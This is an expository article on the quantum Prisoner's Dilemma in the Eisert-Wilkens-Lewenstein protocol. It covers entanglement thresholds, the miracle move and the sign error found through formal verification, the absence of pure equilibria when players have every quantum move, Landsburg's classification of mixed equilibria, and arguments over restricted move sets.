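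Write Alice's move as $wC+yD+zQ$ and Bob's as $w'C+y'D+z'Q$. The ranges of $\theta$ and $\phi$ ensure that none of these coefficients is negative. Alice's payoff is then

$$\Pi_A=w^2\Pi_C+y^2\Pi_D+z^2\Pi_Q-4wz\,w'z'-2wy\,y'z'+8yz\,w'y',$$

where the first three terms contain what she would get by playing plain C, D or Q against Bob's move:

$$\Pi_C=3w'^2+z'^2,\qquad \Pi_D=5w'^2+y'^2,\qquad \Pi_Q=w'^2+5y'^2+3z'^2 .$$

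The last three terms of $\Pi_A$ come from interference. The two that contain $w$ are never positive, so adding some C to a combination of D and Q brings no benefit from interference. Plain C is no better, because

$$0.6\,\Pi_D+0.4\,\Pi_Q=3.4w'^2+2.6y'^2+1.2z'^2>\Pi_C ,$$

so at least one of D and Q beats it. Alice's best reply therefore has $w=0$, and by symmetry Bob's has $w'=0$. Once $w'=0$, the remaining interference term disappears too, leaving

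$$\Pi_A=y^2y'^2+z^2\left(5y'^2+3z'^2\right).$$

The coefficient of $z^2$ is at least 3 and that of $y^2$ is at most 1, so Alice should put all the weight on Q, and Bob should do the same. The argument also covers mixed quantum strategies within the set, because averaging over an opponent's possible moves preserves these inequalities.

### How much entanglement is enough?

The results so far assume maximal entanglement. In *Experimental realization of quantum games on a quantum computer*, Du, Li and colleagues worked out what happens at lower levels, and also tested their predictions in the laboratory. At any $\gamma$, Alice's payoffs from $U(\theta,\phi)$ are

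$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against D:}\quad &\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}+5\sin^2\gamma\,\sin^2\phi\,\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2},\\
\text{against Q:}\quad &\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\left(3-2\sin^2\gamma\cos^2\phi\right)+5\cos^2\gamma\,\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each expression is a weighted average, with weights $\cos^2(\theta/2)$ and $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so Alice does best by putting all the weight on the larger value. Against D, she can get 1 by defecting or $5\sin^2\gamma$ by playing Q. Against Q, she can get 3 by playing Q or $5\cos^2\gamma$ by defecting.

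Mutual defection is an equilibrium as long as $5\sin^2\gamma\le1$, and (Q,Q) is an equilibrium once $5\cos^2\gamma\le3$, which means $\sin^2\gamma\ge\tfrac25$. Between these limits, each player does better by defecting if the other plays Q and by playing Q if the other defects.

| $\sin^2\gamma$ | $\gamma$ in radians | Equilibria found by Du and colleagues | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/5 | 0 to 0.464 | (D,D) | 1 each |
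| 1/5 to 2/5 | 0.464 to 0.685 | (Q,D) and (D,Q) | $5\sin^2\gamma$ for the Q player, $5\cos^2\gamma$ for the defector |
| 2/5 to 1 | 0.685 to 1.571 | (Q,Q) | 3 each |

At each boundary, the players are indifferent, so the equilibria on both sides are valid. Maximal entanglement is therefore not necessary for cooperation, and in the top range, more entanglement doesn't change the equilibrium payoff.

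In the middle range, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player would like to be the only one to defect but mutual defection is the worst result for both. At $\sin^2\gamma=0.3$, for example, two players who both choose Q get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5.

Du and colleagues found it surprising that both equilibria in this range give the players unequal payoffs, although the rules treat the players identically. *Playing Prisoner's Dilemma with Quantum Rules*, by Du, Xu and colleagues, compares this with spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics, in which a system governed by symmetric laws settles into one of several asymmetric states. The two equilibria are symmetric as a pair, since swapping the players turns one into the other, but the players can only end up in one.

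There is also an equal equilibrium if the players may randomize. Suppose that each plays Q with probability $q$ and D otherwise. A player is indifferent between the two moves when

$$3q+5\sin^2\gamma\,(1-q)=5\cos^2\gamma\,q+(1-q),$$

which gives $q=5\sin^2\gamma-1$. No other move in the two-parameter set does better against this mixture. The probability of playing Q rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one, and the payoff rises smoothly from 1 to 3. At $\sin^2\gamma=0.3$, both players choose Q half the time and average 2.25.

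With the sign of $J$ used here, there is also a pure-strategy equilibrium in which both players choose $U(\theta,\pi/2)$ with $\cos^2(\theta/2)=5\sin^2\gamma-1$. It gives the same payoff as the mixed equilibrium, but it does not exist with the opposite sign, which Du and colleagues use.

The two thresholds depend on the numbers in the payoff table. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone, so that $T>R>P>S$. Repeating the calculation with these letters gives

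$$\text{(D,D) survives while }\sin^2\gamma\le\frac{P-S}{T-S},\qquad \text{(Q,Q) holds once }\sin^2\gamma\ge\frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

If $T=5$, $R=4$, $P=2$ and $S=0$, the classical game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the thresholds swap places. Mutual defection is now an equilibrium up to 2/5 and (Q,Q) becomes one at 1/5, so both are equilibria between these values and the players could still end up in the worse one. If $P-S=T-R$, the thresholds coincide and there is no middle range. *Phase-transition-like Behavior of Quantum Games* studies such cases, in which payoff tables that lead to the same classical behavior produce very different quantum games.

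### When only Alice has quantum moves

Eisert and colleagues also considered an unequal version of the game in which Alice may use the whole two-parameter set, but Bob may use only the phase-free moves $U(\theta,0)$, the counterparts of classical mixed strategies.

At maximal entanglement, Alice can get 5 against either of Bob's classical moves, but only if she knows which one he will choose. D pays her 5 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, while Q pays her 1 if he cooperates and 5 if he defects. The miracle move lies halfway between them:

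$$M=U(\pi/2,\pi/2)=\frac{D+Q}{\sqrt2}.$$

Besides guaranteeing Alice at least 3, Eisert and colleagues claimed, it never pays Bob more than ½. To check this, put $w=0$ and $y=z=1/\sqrt2$ for Alice into the payoff formula from the uniqueness proof, with $w'=\cos(\theta/2)$, $y'=\sin(\theta/2)$ and $z'=0$ for Bob:

$$\Pi_A=\tfrac12\left(5w'^2+y'^2\right)+\tfrac12\left(w'^2+5y'^2\right)+4w'y'=3+2\sin\theta .$$

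Bob gets $\tfrac12(1-\sin\theta)$. Since $\theta$ lies between 0 and $\pi$, $\sin\theta$ is never negative and both claims hold.

Alice can average exactly 3 without interference, whatever Bob does, by tossing a fair coin and playing D on heads and Q on tails. This gives her the first two terms of the formula. Combining D and Q in one quantum move adds the interference term, $2\sin\theta$, which is largest when Bob plays $E=U(\pi/2,0)$, the quantum equivalent of tossing a fair coin between C and D. The referee then records DC every time, so Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0.

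Flitney and Abbott extended the idea in *Advantage of a quantum player over a classical one* by deriving four miracle moves, one for each outcome a quantum player might prefer.

Eisert and colleagues suggested that Alice could also play M in every round of a repeated game. They expected this to outperform tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move, which had won a well-known computer tournament. They added that the argument depends on Bob being restricted to classical moves. If Bob may use the two-parameter set too, he can answer M with Q for a payoff of 4.

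With less entanglement, Alice's guarantee is smaller. Let $m$ be the most she can be sure of receiving, on average, whether Bob plays C or D. Eisert and colleagues found that $m$ is 1 without entanglement and 3 at maximal entanglement, and that Alice should stop playing D once $\gamma$ exceeds $\arcsin(1/\sqrt5)\approx0.464$. They plotted the values in between, which one can also calculate from the payoffs. Writing $g$ for $\sin^2\gamma$,

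$$m=\begin{cases}1 & g\le\tfrac15,\\[2pt] 5g & \tfrac15\le g\le\tfrac37,\\[2pt] \dfrac{27g-3}{7g+1} & g\ge\tfrac37 .\end{cases}$$

Alice should play D in the first range and Q in the second. In the third, Q would give her too low a payoff if Bob cooperates, so she mixes in some D, with weight $y^2=(7g-3)/(7g+1)$. This weight reaches ½ at maximal entanglement, where her best move is M.

The threshold is the same as the one at which (D,D) stops being an equilibrium in the equal game, because in both cases it is the point at which Q starts to give a higher payoff than D against a defector. Eisert and colleagues compared Alice's sudden change from D to Q to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing. Her guaranteed payoff doesn't jump at the threshold, though. It is 1 up to that point and then starts to rise.

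### The sign error

The miracle move fails with the plus sign originally printed in $J$, but nobody noticed for about twenty years. Anthony Bordg and Yijun He discovered the problem while formalizing the game in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if it can check every step.

*Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (Bordg, Lachnitt and He, 2020) describes a formal proof that mutual defection is not an equilibrium at maximal entanglement, and that (Q,Q) is both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal within the two-parameter set.

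In a November 2019 comment, Bordg and He calculated Bob's payoff when Alice plays M, $\tfrac12(1+\sin\theta)$, alongside Alice's, $3-2\sin\theta$. Bob gets ½ from C or D, but if he plays E, both players get 1. Bordg and He therefore concluded that M offers no advantage.

Their calculation is right for the gate with the plus sign. To see why the sign matters so much, take M against E. Alice's move contains D and Q in equal parts, and Bob's contains C and D in equal parts, so there are four combinations of named moves. Each contributes an amplitude of size ½ to one of two records:

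| Alice's part | Bob's part | Record | Amplitude with minus sign in $J$ | Amplitude with plus sign in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | C | DD | −½ | +½ |
| D | D | DD | +½ | +½ |
| Q | D | DC | −½ | +½ |
| D | C | DC | −½ | −½ |

With the minus sign, the two amplitudes for DD cancel and those for DC add up to −1, so the referee always records DC and Alice gets 5. With the plus sign, the amplitudes for DC cancel instead, so the referee always records DD and both players get 1.

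For other values of $\theta$, the cancellation is only partial, which produces the difference between $3+2\sin\theta$ and $3-2\sin\theta$. If Bob plays plain C or D, there is no interference because only one combination leads to each record. The miracle move M then gives Alice a payoff of 3 whichever sign $J$ has, so checking M against only these two moves would not have revealed the mistake.

According to Bordg and colleagues, Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein acknowledged the error in their 1999 paper when told about it. Their correction, a minus sign in $J$, restores the guarantee of 3.

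The corrected preprint, dated March 2020, has a slip of its own, however. It still defines the miracle move as $U(\pi/2,\pi/2)$, but the matrix printed next to that definition is now

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}i&-1\\1&-i\end{pmatrix}=\frac{Q-D}{\sqrt2},$$

whereas the paper's own formula for $U(\theta,\phi)$ gives $(Q+D)/\sqrt2$. Reversing the sign of D reverses the interference term again, so the printed matrix earns only $3-2\sin\theta$ with the corrected gate. The definition $U(\pi/2,\pi/2)$ is the one to use.

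The definition of $m$ also changes in the preprint. The original definition was the minimum over all of Bob's phase-free moves, while the corrected one is the minimum over only C and D. With the corrected sign, the two definitions give the same result, because interference from Bob's intermediate moves can only add to Alice's payoff.

The correction also affects the comment's criticism of Flitney and Abbott's review, *An introduction to quantum game theory*. Bordg and He wrote that the review had repeated the mistake and supported it with "erroneous computations", but the payoffs they objected to, $3+2\sin\theta$ for Alice and $\tfrac12(1-\sin\theta)$ for Bob, are correct for the gate with the minus sign.

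Lawrence Paulson, who led the Isabelle project at Cambridge, mentioned the discovery in a mailing-list discussion about whether formalization had ever exposed significant errors. In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* (2020), he argued that this error was significant because other papers had cited the original nearly a thousand times.

The sign does not affect the (Q,Q) equilibrium, because the interference terms disappear when either player plays plain Q. It also does not affect Alice's guarantee against a classical Bob, because with the gate as originally printed she could still average 3 by tossing a coin between D and Q.

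## What happens when players may use every quantum move?

The (Q,Q) equilibrium depends on leaving out X, which earns 5 against Q. Benjamin and Hayden pointed this out in March 2000, in a comment that *Physical Review Letters* published the following year. They doubted that any physical limitation could justify leaving X out, and they proved that the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma has no equilibrium in pure strategies when entanglement is maximal and the players may use the full set of moves.

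### Every move has a perfect counter-move

The proof relies on the property behind the quaternion description, that Bob can reproduce the effect of any move of Alice's by acting on his own qubit. For every move $U$ of hers there is a move $V$ such that

$$(U\otimes C)\,J|CC\rangle=(C\otimes V)\,J|CC\rangle .$$

Bob can therefore undo Alice's move from his side and then flip his qubit. He does both at once by playing $DV^\dagger$:

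$$J^\dagger(U\otimes DV^\dagger)J|CC\rangle=J^\dagger(C\otimes DV^\dagger V)J|CC\rangle=J^\dagger(C\otimes D)J|CC\rangle .$$

The result is the same as if Alice had cooperated and Bob had defected, so Bob gets 5 and Alice gets 0. If Alice plays Q, then $V$ is also Q, and $DQ^\dagger$ is exactly X. Alice can counter any move of Bob's in the same way.

Bob can't use this trick reliably in a real round, because he doesn't see Alice's move before making his own. But in an equilibrium, neither player would want to switch even if they knew what the other was playing. Here, each player is content only when getting 5. They can't both get 5, so at least one always wants to switch.

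Landsburg derives the same result from quaternions and extends it to other payoff tables. If Alice plays the quaternion $p$, Bob can choose any unit quaternion $r$ and play $q=p^{-1}r$, which makes the product $pq$ equal to $r$. He can therefore give the four outcomes any probabilities he likes. A pure equilibrium is possible only if a single outcome gives both players their highest payoff. For example, if mutual cooperation paid 6 each instead of 3, (C,C) would be an equilibrium of both the quantum game and the classical one. Landsburg concludes that pure equilibria are "both rare and uninteresting".

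Avishai states a looser exception in *Some Topics in Quantum Games* (2013), that a pure quantum equilibrium exists whenever the classical game has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. Chicken is a counterexample. Both of its classical pure equilibria are Pareto efficient, but each player prefers a different one, so whatever pure moves they choose, at least one player would gain by switching to the counter-move.

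Eisert and Wilkens accepted the result in their lecture notes, where they wrote that it is wrong to expect a larger set of moves to lead to a more efficient solution. Adding more classical moves doesn't restore pure equilibria either. Benjamin and Hayden noted that their argument also applies to larger symmetric games. In *Quantum two-players games, Entanglement and Nash equilibria*, Bolonek-Lasoń (2014) proved that maximally entangled games with any number of classical moves have no pure equilibrium except a trivial one.

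### The game with four moves

Adding X to the three-by-three game of the previous section gives this table:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: Q | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Alice: D | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Alice: Q | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Alice: X | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

For both players, the best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is Q, the best reply to Q is X, and the best reply to X is C.

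If the players start at (Q,Q) and take turns switching to their best reply, Alice first switches to X. Bob answers X with C, Alice answers C with D, and Bob answers D with Q. Alice then returns to X, and the cycle repeats. Each switch gives the player who makes it a payoff of 5.

The elimination argument that led to (Q,Q) also fails, because C, the first move it discarded, is now the best reply to X.

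### Two equilibria in mixed strategies

Players can avoid being countered by choosing at random. Suppose Bob plays each of the four moves with probability 1/4. Each of Alice's rows contains the payoffs 3, 0, 1 and 5, so she averages

$$\frac{3+0+1+5}{4}=2.25$$

whatever she plays. Since she has nothing to gain from any particular move, she may as well randomize in the same way, which leaves Bob indifferent too. The two random strategies are therefore an equilibrium.

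Benjamin and Hayden used a different version of this strategy, in which a player draws a move uniformly from all of SU(2). Transferring the opponent's move to the same qubit shifts this distribution but leaves it uniform, so all four outcomes remain equally likely even if the opponent plays a move between the four named ones.

Eisert and Wilkens found a better equilibrium, in which the players randomize over different pairs of moves. Alice tosses a fair coin between C and Q, and Bob tosses one between D and X:

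| | Bob: D | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Alice: Q | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

Each of them averages 2.5. To show that this is an equilibrium of the full game, we also have to rule out every other reply. Landsburg's 2006 working paper does so with quaternions. In the notation used here, if Bob replies to Alice's mixture with $w'C+x'X+y'D+z'Q$, his payoff is

$$\Pi_B=2\,(w'^2+z'^2)+\tfrac52\,(x'^2+y'^2).$$

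The first term comes from C and Q, which lead to CC and DD equally often and so give Bob an average payoff of 2. The second comes from D and X, which lead to CD and DC equally often. The squares add up to 1, so Bob can't get more than 2.5, and he gets that much from any combination of D and X. The formula for Alice's reply to Bob's mixture is the same with the coefficients exchanged, so C and Q are her best moves. The coins have to be fair, because if Bob played D more often than X, Alice would stop mixing and always play Q.

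The players can also reach this equilibrium by measuring their qubits. Tossing a coin between C and Q has the same effect on a qubit as measuring whether it is in state $|C\rangle$ or $|D\rangle$ and ignoring the result, because both destroy the phase. Bob's mixture is equivalent to measuring his qubit and then flipping it. Eisert and Wilkens also considered players who may perform any physical operation on their qubit, including measurements. The pair "Alice measures, Bob measures and flips", which they presented as a new equilibrium, is this same 2.5 equilibrium.

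### When random play pays better or worse than the classical game

Both mixed equilibria yield more than the 1 that classical players get by defecting, but less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. Benjamin and Hayden showed that this ordering depends on the payoff table. They gave one Prisoner's Dilemma in which uniform play yields less than mutual defection, and another in which it yields more than mutual cooperation.

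*Infinitely Repeated Quantum Games and Strategic Efficiency* (2020) gives the two-move equilibrium's general payoff as either $(T+S)/2$ or $(R+P)/2$, using the letters from the previous section. Repeating the calculation above with these letters shows that the payoff is the larger of the two. If $T+S$ is larger, one player mixes C and Q while the other mixes D and X. If $R+P$ is larger, both can mix C and Q.

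| $R, T, S, P$ | Mutual defection | Uniform play | Two-move equilibrium | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 0, 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 0, 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3, 9, 0, 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 3 |

In the second row, uniform play leaves the players worse off than if they had never had quantum moves, although the two-move equilibrium still gives them more than defection does. In the third row, classical players could do just as well by taking turns defecting. They would average 4.5, because one-sided defection gives the two players a total of 9, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such tables by requiring $2R>T+S$. Under that condition, no strategies of any kind can give both players more than $R$.

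*Pareto Efficiency of Mixed Quantum Strategy Equilibria* (2021) compares classical and quantum equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and two versions of Chicken. It reports that equilibria in mixtures of these four moves are closer to Pareto optimal than the classical ones.

With more than one equilibrium, the players also have to settle on the same one. The 2.5 equilibrium requires one player to mix C and Q and the other to mix D and X. If both choose the same mixture, they average only 2. Eisert and Wilkens therefore expected players to choose uniform play as a focal point (an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it). They argued that uniform play is the only equilibrium without a twin, which is another equilibrium with the same payoffs, found by swapping the players' strategies or by surrounding each move with Q and its inverse.

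Uniform play is the easiest equilibrium to find, but Landsburg's results make coordinating on it less attractive, because no equilibrium of the maximally entangled game gives either player a lower payoff.

### Landsburg's classification

A mixed quantum strategy can be any probability distribution over a continuum of moves, so a direct search for equilibria looks hopeless. Landsburg's first theorem makes the problem manageable by showing that any mixed strategy is equivalent to one that uses at most four moves.

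Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński (2015), in *On Nash equilibria in Eisert-Lewenstein-Wilkens game*, give a particularly clear version of the proof. For any fixed move of Alice's, the probability of each outcome is the square of a sum in which each of Bob's four coordinates $q_0,\dots,q_3$ appears once, multiplied by a constant. If Bob randomizes, his strategy affects the average only through the numbers

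$$S_{ab}=\text{the average of } q_a q_b .$$

These form a symmetric four-by-four matrix. Every such matrix has four perpendicular eigenvectors, and here the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1. Bob can therefore play the four eigenvectors as moves, with the eigenvalues as their probabilities. This doesn't change the matrix, so it doesn't change Alice's payoff from any move she makes. For a uniform draw from SU(2), all four eigenvalues are 1/4, so playing C, D, Q and X equally often has the same effect.

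A second theorem describes Alice's best replies to a fixed mixed strategy. Her payoff is a quadratic function of her four coordinates, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of another symmetric matrix. Her best replies are the corresponding eigenvectors, so if two different moves are both best replies, every normalized combination of them is too, as with D and X above.

Equilibria also come in continuous families. If Alice multiplies all her moves by a unit quaternion $u$ on the right, and Bob multiplies all of his by $u^{-1}$ on the left, every product $pq$ stays the same. Landsburg counts such equilibria as equivalent. His main theorem covers generic games, in which each player's four payoffs are all different and so are the six sums of two payoffs. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these. Up to equivalence, every equilibrium is of one of five types:

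- Each player uses four perpendicular moves with probability 1/4 each.
- Each player uses three of the four quaternions $1,\mathbf i,\mathbf j,\mathbf k$.
- Each player uses two perpendicular moves with probability 1/2 each, and the same quaternion turns one move into the other in both pairs.
- Each player uses two perpendicular moves whose coordinates satisfy a restrictive condition that Landsburg calls "intertwining".
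- Each player uses a single move from $1,\mathbf i,\mathbf j,\mathbf k$.

The proof considers each number of moves a player might mix. If Alice plays a single move, Bob can bring about his favorite outcome, and in a generic game only one move does so (apart from its sign). He therefore plays a single move too. If Alice mixes four perpendicular moves, all four must be best replies, so every move is a best reply and gives her the same payoff. This forces Bob to give four moves equal weight. Most of the proof deals with mixes of two or three moves, for which Landsburg derives an equation that every best reply must satisfy. Its solutions leave only the arrangements in the list.

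Intertwining is the hardest condition to picture. When none of the coordinates is zero, it requires the four ratios between the coordinates of one pair of quaternions to match those of another pair, in some order. The solutions form about fifteen families, nearly all easy to recognize.

Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński apply the classification to the original payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. They find that every equilibrium in which a player uses two moves is equivalent to the one that pays 2.5, and that no equilibrium uses exactly three moves. They mistakenly state that uniform play over four moves is not an equilibrium. It is one, because the table above shows that each player is indifferent among all moves. With this correction, their classification leaves two possible equilibrium payoffs, 2.25 and 2.5.

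### A guaranteed minimum

Landsburg also proves that in any equilibrium of any maximally entangled two-by-two game, each player gets at least the average of their own four payoffs. He uses the fact that the eigenvalues of the payoff matrix add up to the sum of the four payoffs, so the largest is at least their average. The result also follows directly from the fact that a player who chooses uniformly among C, D, Q and X gets exactly the average whatever the opponent does, so a best reply must earn at least that much.

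In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two guarantees together mean that each player gets exactly the average of their four payoffs, which can differ a good deal from the classical result. Suppose Alice's payoffs are 2 and 3 in her first row and 0 and 1 in her second, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Classically, Alice plays the first row, Bob plays the first column, and she gets 2. In the quantum game she gets 1.5, because Bob can also reach the outcomes in her second row.

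The same result shows that players have no reason to abandon the entangled particles. If Alice discards hers and returns a fresh, unentangled qubit, the referee's joint measurement produces all four outcomes with equal probability, whatever either player does. Her expected payoff is then the average of her four possible payoffs, and every equilibrium gives her at least that much. All the equilibria therefore remain equilibria when players may opt out in this way.

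### Less than maximal entanglement

With weaker entanglement, the players can no longer counter every move perfectly, so pure equilibria become possible again. (Q,Q) is not one of them, however. X beats Q at every level of entanglement. Reversing the order of D and X changes the sign of their product, and so does reversing the order of D and Q. The two sign changes cancel, so $X\otimes Q$ commutes with $J$, and the gate and its inverse drop out:

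$$J^\dagger(X\otimes Q)J|CC\rangle=(X\otimes Q)|CC\rangle .$$

The referee records DC every time, and Alice gets 5. This is unsurprising without entanglement, because Q is then just a way of cooperating and X is a way of defecting.

The protocol gives the other payoffs too. Writing $g$ for $\sin^2\gamma$, Alice's are:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: Q | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | $3$ | $0$ | $3-2g$ | $5g$ |
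| Alice: D | $5$ | $1$ | $5-5g$ | $1+2g$ |
| Alice: Q | $3-2g$ | $5g$ | $3$ | $0$ |
| Alice: X | $5-5g$ | $1+2g$ | $5$ | $1$ |

Bob's payoffs follow by symmetry. If Alice plays a combination $wC+xX+yD+zQ$ against one of these four moves, her payoff is the average of the entries in that column, weighted by $w^2$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $z^2$. No combination can do better than the best single entry in that column, so the table is enough to check equilibria of the full game.

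With any entanglement, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because X earns $1+2g$ against D while D earns only 1. The pair (D,X) is an equilibrium instead, as long as $1+2g\ge5g$, which means $g\le\tfrac13$. Each player gets $1+2g$, because the referee records CC with probability $g$ and DD otherwise. The players can apply equal and opposite phases without changing the outcome, so there are infinitely many such equilibria. In one of them, both players use the same move, $(D+X)/\sqrt2$.

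For a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition becomes

$$\sin^2\gamma\le\frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(T-R)} .$$

The right-hand side is always less than 1, so these equilibria disappear before entanglement becomes maximal. Above the limit, the best replies in the four-move table form the same cycle as before, and no pure equilibrium remains. *Constructing Entanglers in 2-Players–N-Strategies Quantum Game* (2014) describes such a critical level for any two-by-two game with a classical equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient. According to the paper, the equilibrium payoffs approach those of cooperation as entanglement rises toward the critical level. This is not true for the standard payoffs, where each player's equilibrium payoff reaches only $\tfrac53$ at $g=\tfrac13$, well short of the 3 from cooperation.

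*Nash states versus eigenstates for many-body quantum systems* (2024) characterizes the pure equilibria by the state of the two qubits after both players have moved. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a "Nash maximum state" of the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither player could gain by rotating their own qubit. These rotations don't change how entangled the qubits are, so a Nash maximum state can be reached only in games that start with the same amount of entanglement. A game therefore has a pure equilibrium only if there is a Nash maximum state with its initial entanglement.

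Mixed equilibria are available throughout. The table gives these examples:

| $\sin^2\gamma$ | Equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | One player uses D, the other X | $1+2g$ each |
| 0 to 2/3 | Both mix D and X equally | $1+g$ each |
| 2/3 to 1 | One mixes C and Q equally, the other D and X | $2.5g$ for the first, $5-2.5g$ for the second |
| 1 | Both play uniformly at random | 2.25 each |

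The equilibrium that gives each player 2.5 at maximal entanglement exists down to $g=\tfrac23$, but the payoffs become more unequal as $g$ falls. At $g=\tfrac23$, the player mixing C and Q gets about 1.67 and the other gets about 3.33.

Uniform play is an equilibrium only at maximal entanglement. Below that, Bob can respond with D and get $3-\tfrac34g$, more than 2.25. Landsburg's working paper used uniform play to give an easy proof that every maximally entangled game has an equilibrium, so for weaker entanglement this must be proved another way.

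Ferraris and Umanità supplied one in July 2026. They prove that every two-by-two game in the EWL protocol has at least one equilibrium in mixed quantum strategies, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Like Nash's theorem for classical games, theirs follows from a fixed-point argument. It considers the rule that takes any pair of strategies and returns each player's best replies to the other. A pair that is among its own best replies is an equilibrium. Such a pair must exist under three conditions:

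- The set of mixed strategies is compact, which ensures that a best reply exists, and convex, so that a mixture of two strategies is also a strategy.
- Any mixture of best replies is itself a best reply.
- Payoffs vary continuously, so that the limit of a sequence of best replies is still a best reply.

Ferraris and Umanità show that all three hold for probability distributions over SU(2). The proof doesn't identify the equilibrium or its payoff.

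The reduction to four moves still works below maximal entanglement, although the quaternion product fails there. Ferraris and Umanità motivate their existence theorem by saying that Landsburg's reduction fails in this case. But their own formula makes each outcome's probability a quadratic function of either player's four coordinates, and the proof of the four-move theorem requires only this. One could therefore also prove existence with the ordinary finite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, using the matrices $S_{ab}$ in place of probability distributions.

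Ferraris and Umanità also say that their theorem extends to any locally compact subset of SU(2), but this claim is too broad. The phase-free moves $U(\theta,0)$ with $\theta<\pi$ form a locally compact set in which players can come as close to D as they like but can't play it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without entanglement, a larger $\theta$ always gives a player a higher payoff, so neither player has a best reply and there is no equilibrium. The extension holds for sets that include their boundary points, such as the two-parameter set.

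## Can a restricted set of quantum moves be justified?

Cooperation is an equilibrium of the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma only if neither player is allowed to play X, the counter to Q. The two-parameter set excludes X, so the strength of the result depends on the reason for excluding it.

### Rules, equipment and convenience

Every game restricts its players. Chess, for example, doesn't let a player move twice in a row. A referee may just as legitimately require players to choose from the two-parameter set, and for that game the proof that (Q,Q) is an equilibrium is correct. This defense is good enough if the aim is to design a game in which people cooperate, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out what quantum moves do to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a different set of allowed moves would give a different answer.

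The players' equipment might also limit them. Iqbal and Abbott accept a restricted set when a physical constraint rules out the other operations, but they want independent grounds for the constraint. Such a constraint is hard to think of. Flitney and Hollenberg, in *Nash equilibria in quantum games with generalized two-parameter strategies*, point out that limiting players to unitary operations makes physical sense, since these are the reversible ones, but they find no such justification for the two-parameter set. The apparatus would have to be able to flip a qubit and change its phase, but not to flip it with a different phase.

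Du, Xu and colleagues give a more practical reason in *Nash Equilibrium in the Quantum Battle of Sexes Game*. They restrict the moves because players with the full set almost never have a pure equilibrium. In their notation, a general move has two phases, $\varphi$ and $\psi$, and they keep only the moves with $\psi=\varphi$. Keeping those with $\psi=-\varphi$ would also produce pure equilibria, but different ones, so their argument doesn't favor either set. The game also has a solution without the restriction, because the full game has equilibria in mixed strategies.

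### Two permitted moves in a row

A set of moves is closed under composition if doing one of its moves after another always gives a move in the set. The classical pair C and D is closed, since flipping a qubit twice restores it. The two-parameter set is not:

$$QD=X,\qquad DQ=-X .$$

The operation on the right acts first, and the minus sign has no observable effect. A player may therefore flip the qubit or change its phase with Q, but may not do one after the other. According to Flitney and Hollenberg, Benjamin and Hayden had already raised this objection.

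A player who could use the two-parameter set repeatedly could perform any quantum move, because every unitary operation on a qubit consists of a phase change, a phase-free move $U(\theta,0)$ and another phase change. To prevent this, the referee would have to take the qubit back after a single operation, so the limit would come from the rules rather than the equipment.

### Renaming the moves

In *Strong isomorphism in Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein type quantum games*, Frackiewicz (2018) proposes a test from game theory instead of physics. Renaming or reordering the moves of a classical game doesn't change the game. Game theorists call the two versions isomorphic, and their equilibria correspond exactly. Frackiewicz argues that the quantum versions of isomorphic games should be isomorphic too.

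The EWL protocol already meets a similar requirement, whatever moves the players have. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant changes the quantum payoffs in the same way and leaves every equilibrium unchanged.

Renaming is more troublesome, because the protocol turns the first move on the list into "leave the qubit alone" and the second into "flip it". If the referee lists defection first, a player defects by leaving the qubit alone and cooperates by flipping it, though the classical game is unchanged. Frackiewicz and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible extensions of classical to quantum games combining three strategies*, worked out what happens when both players then receive Q as a third move.

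The result is easiest to see by translating the new game back into the old names, which means exchanging C and D in each player's record. Flips commute with the inverse gate, so exchanging the letters in a player's record has the same effect as adding a flip after that player's move. With the extra flip, C becomes D, D becomes C (apart from a sign) and Q becomes $DQ=-X$. Adding Q after the renaming therefore amounts to adding X to the original game:

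| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Alice: D | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Alice: X | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is X, and the best reply to X is C, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only mixed equilibrium, each player chooses D with probability 14/25, X with probability 9/25 and C with probability 2/25, for an average payoff of 2.04. Under the original names, adding Q gave each player a payoff of 3.

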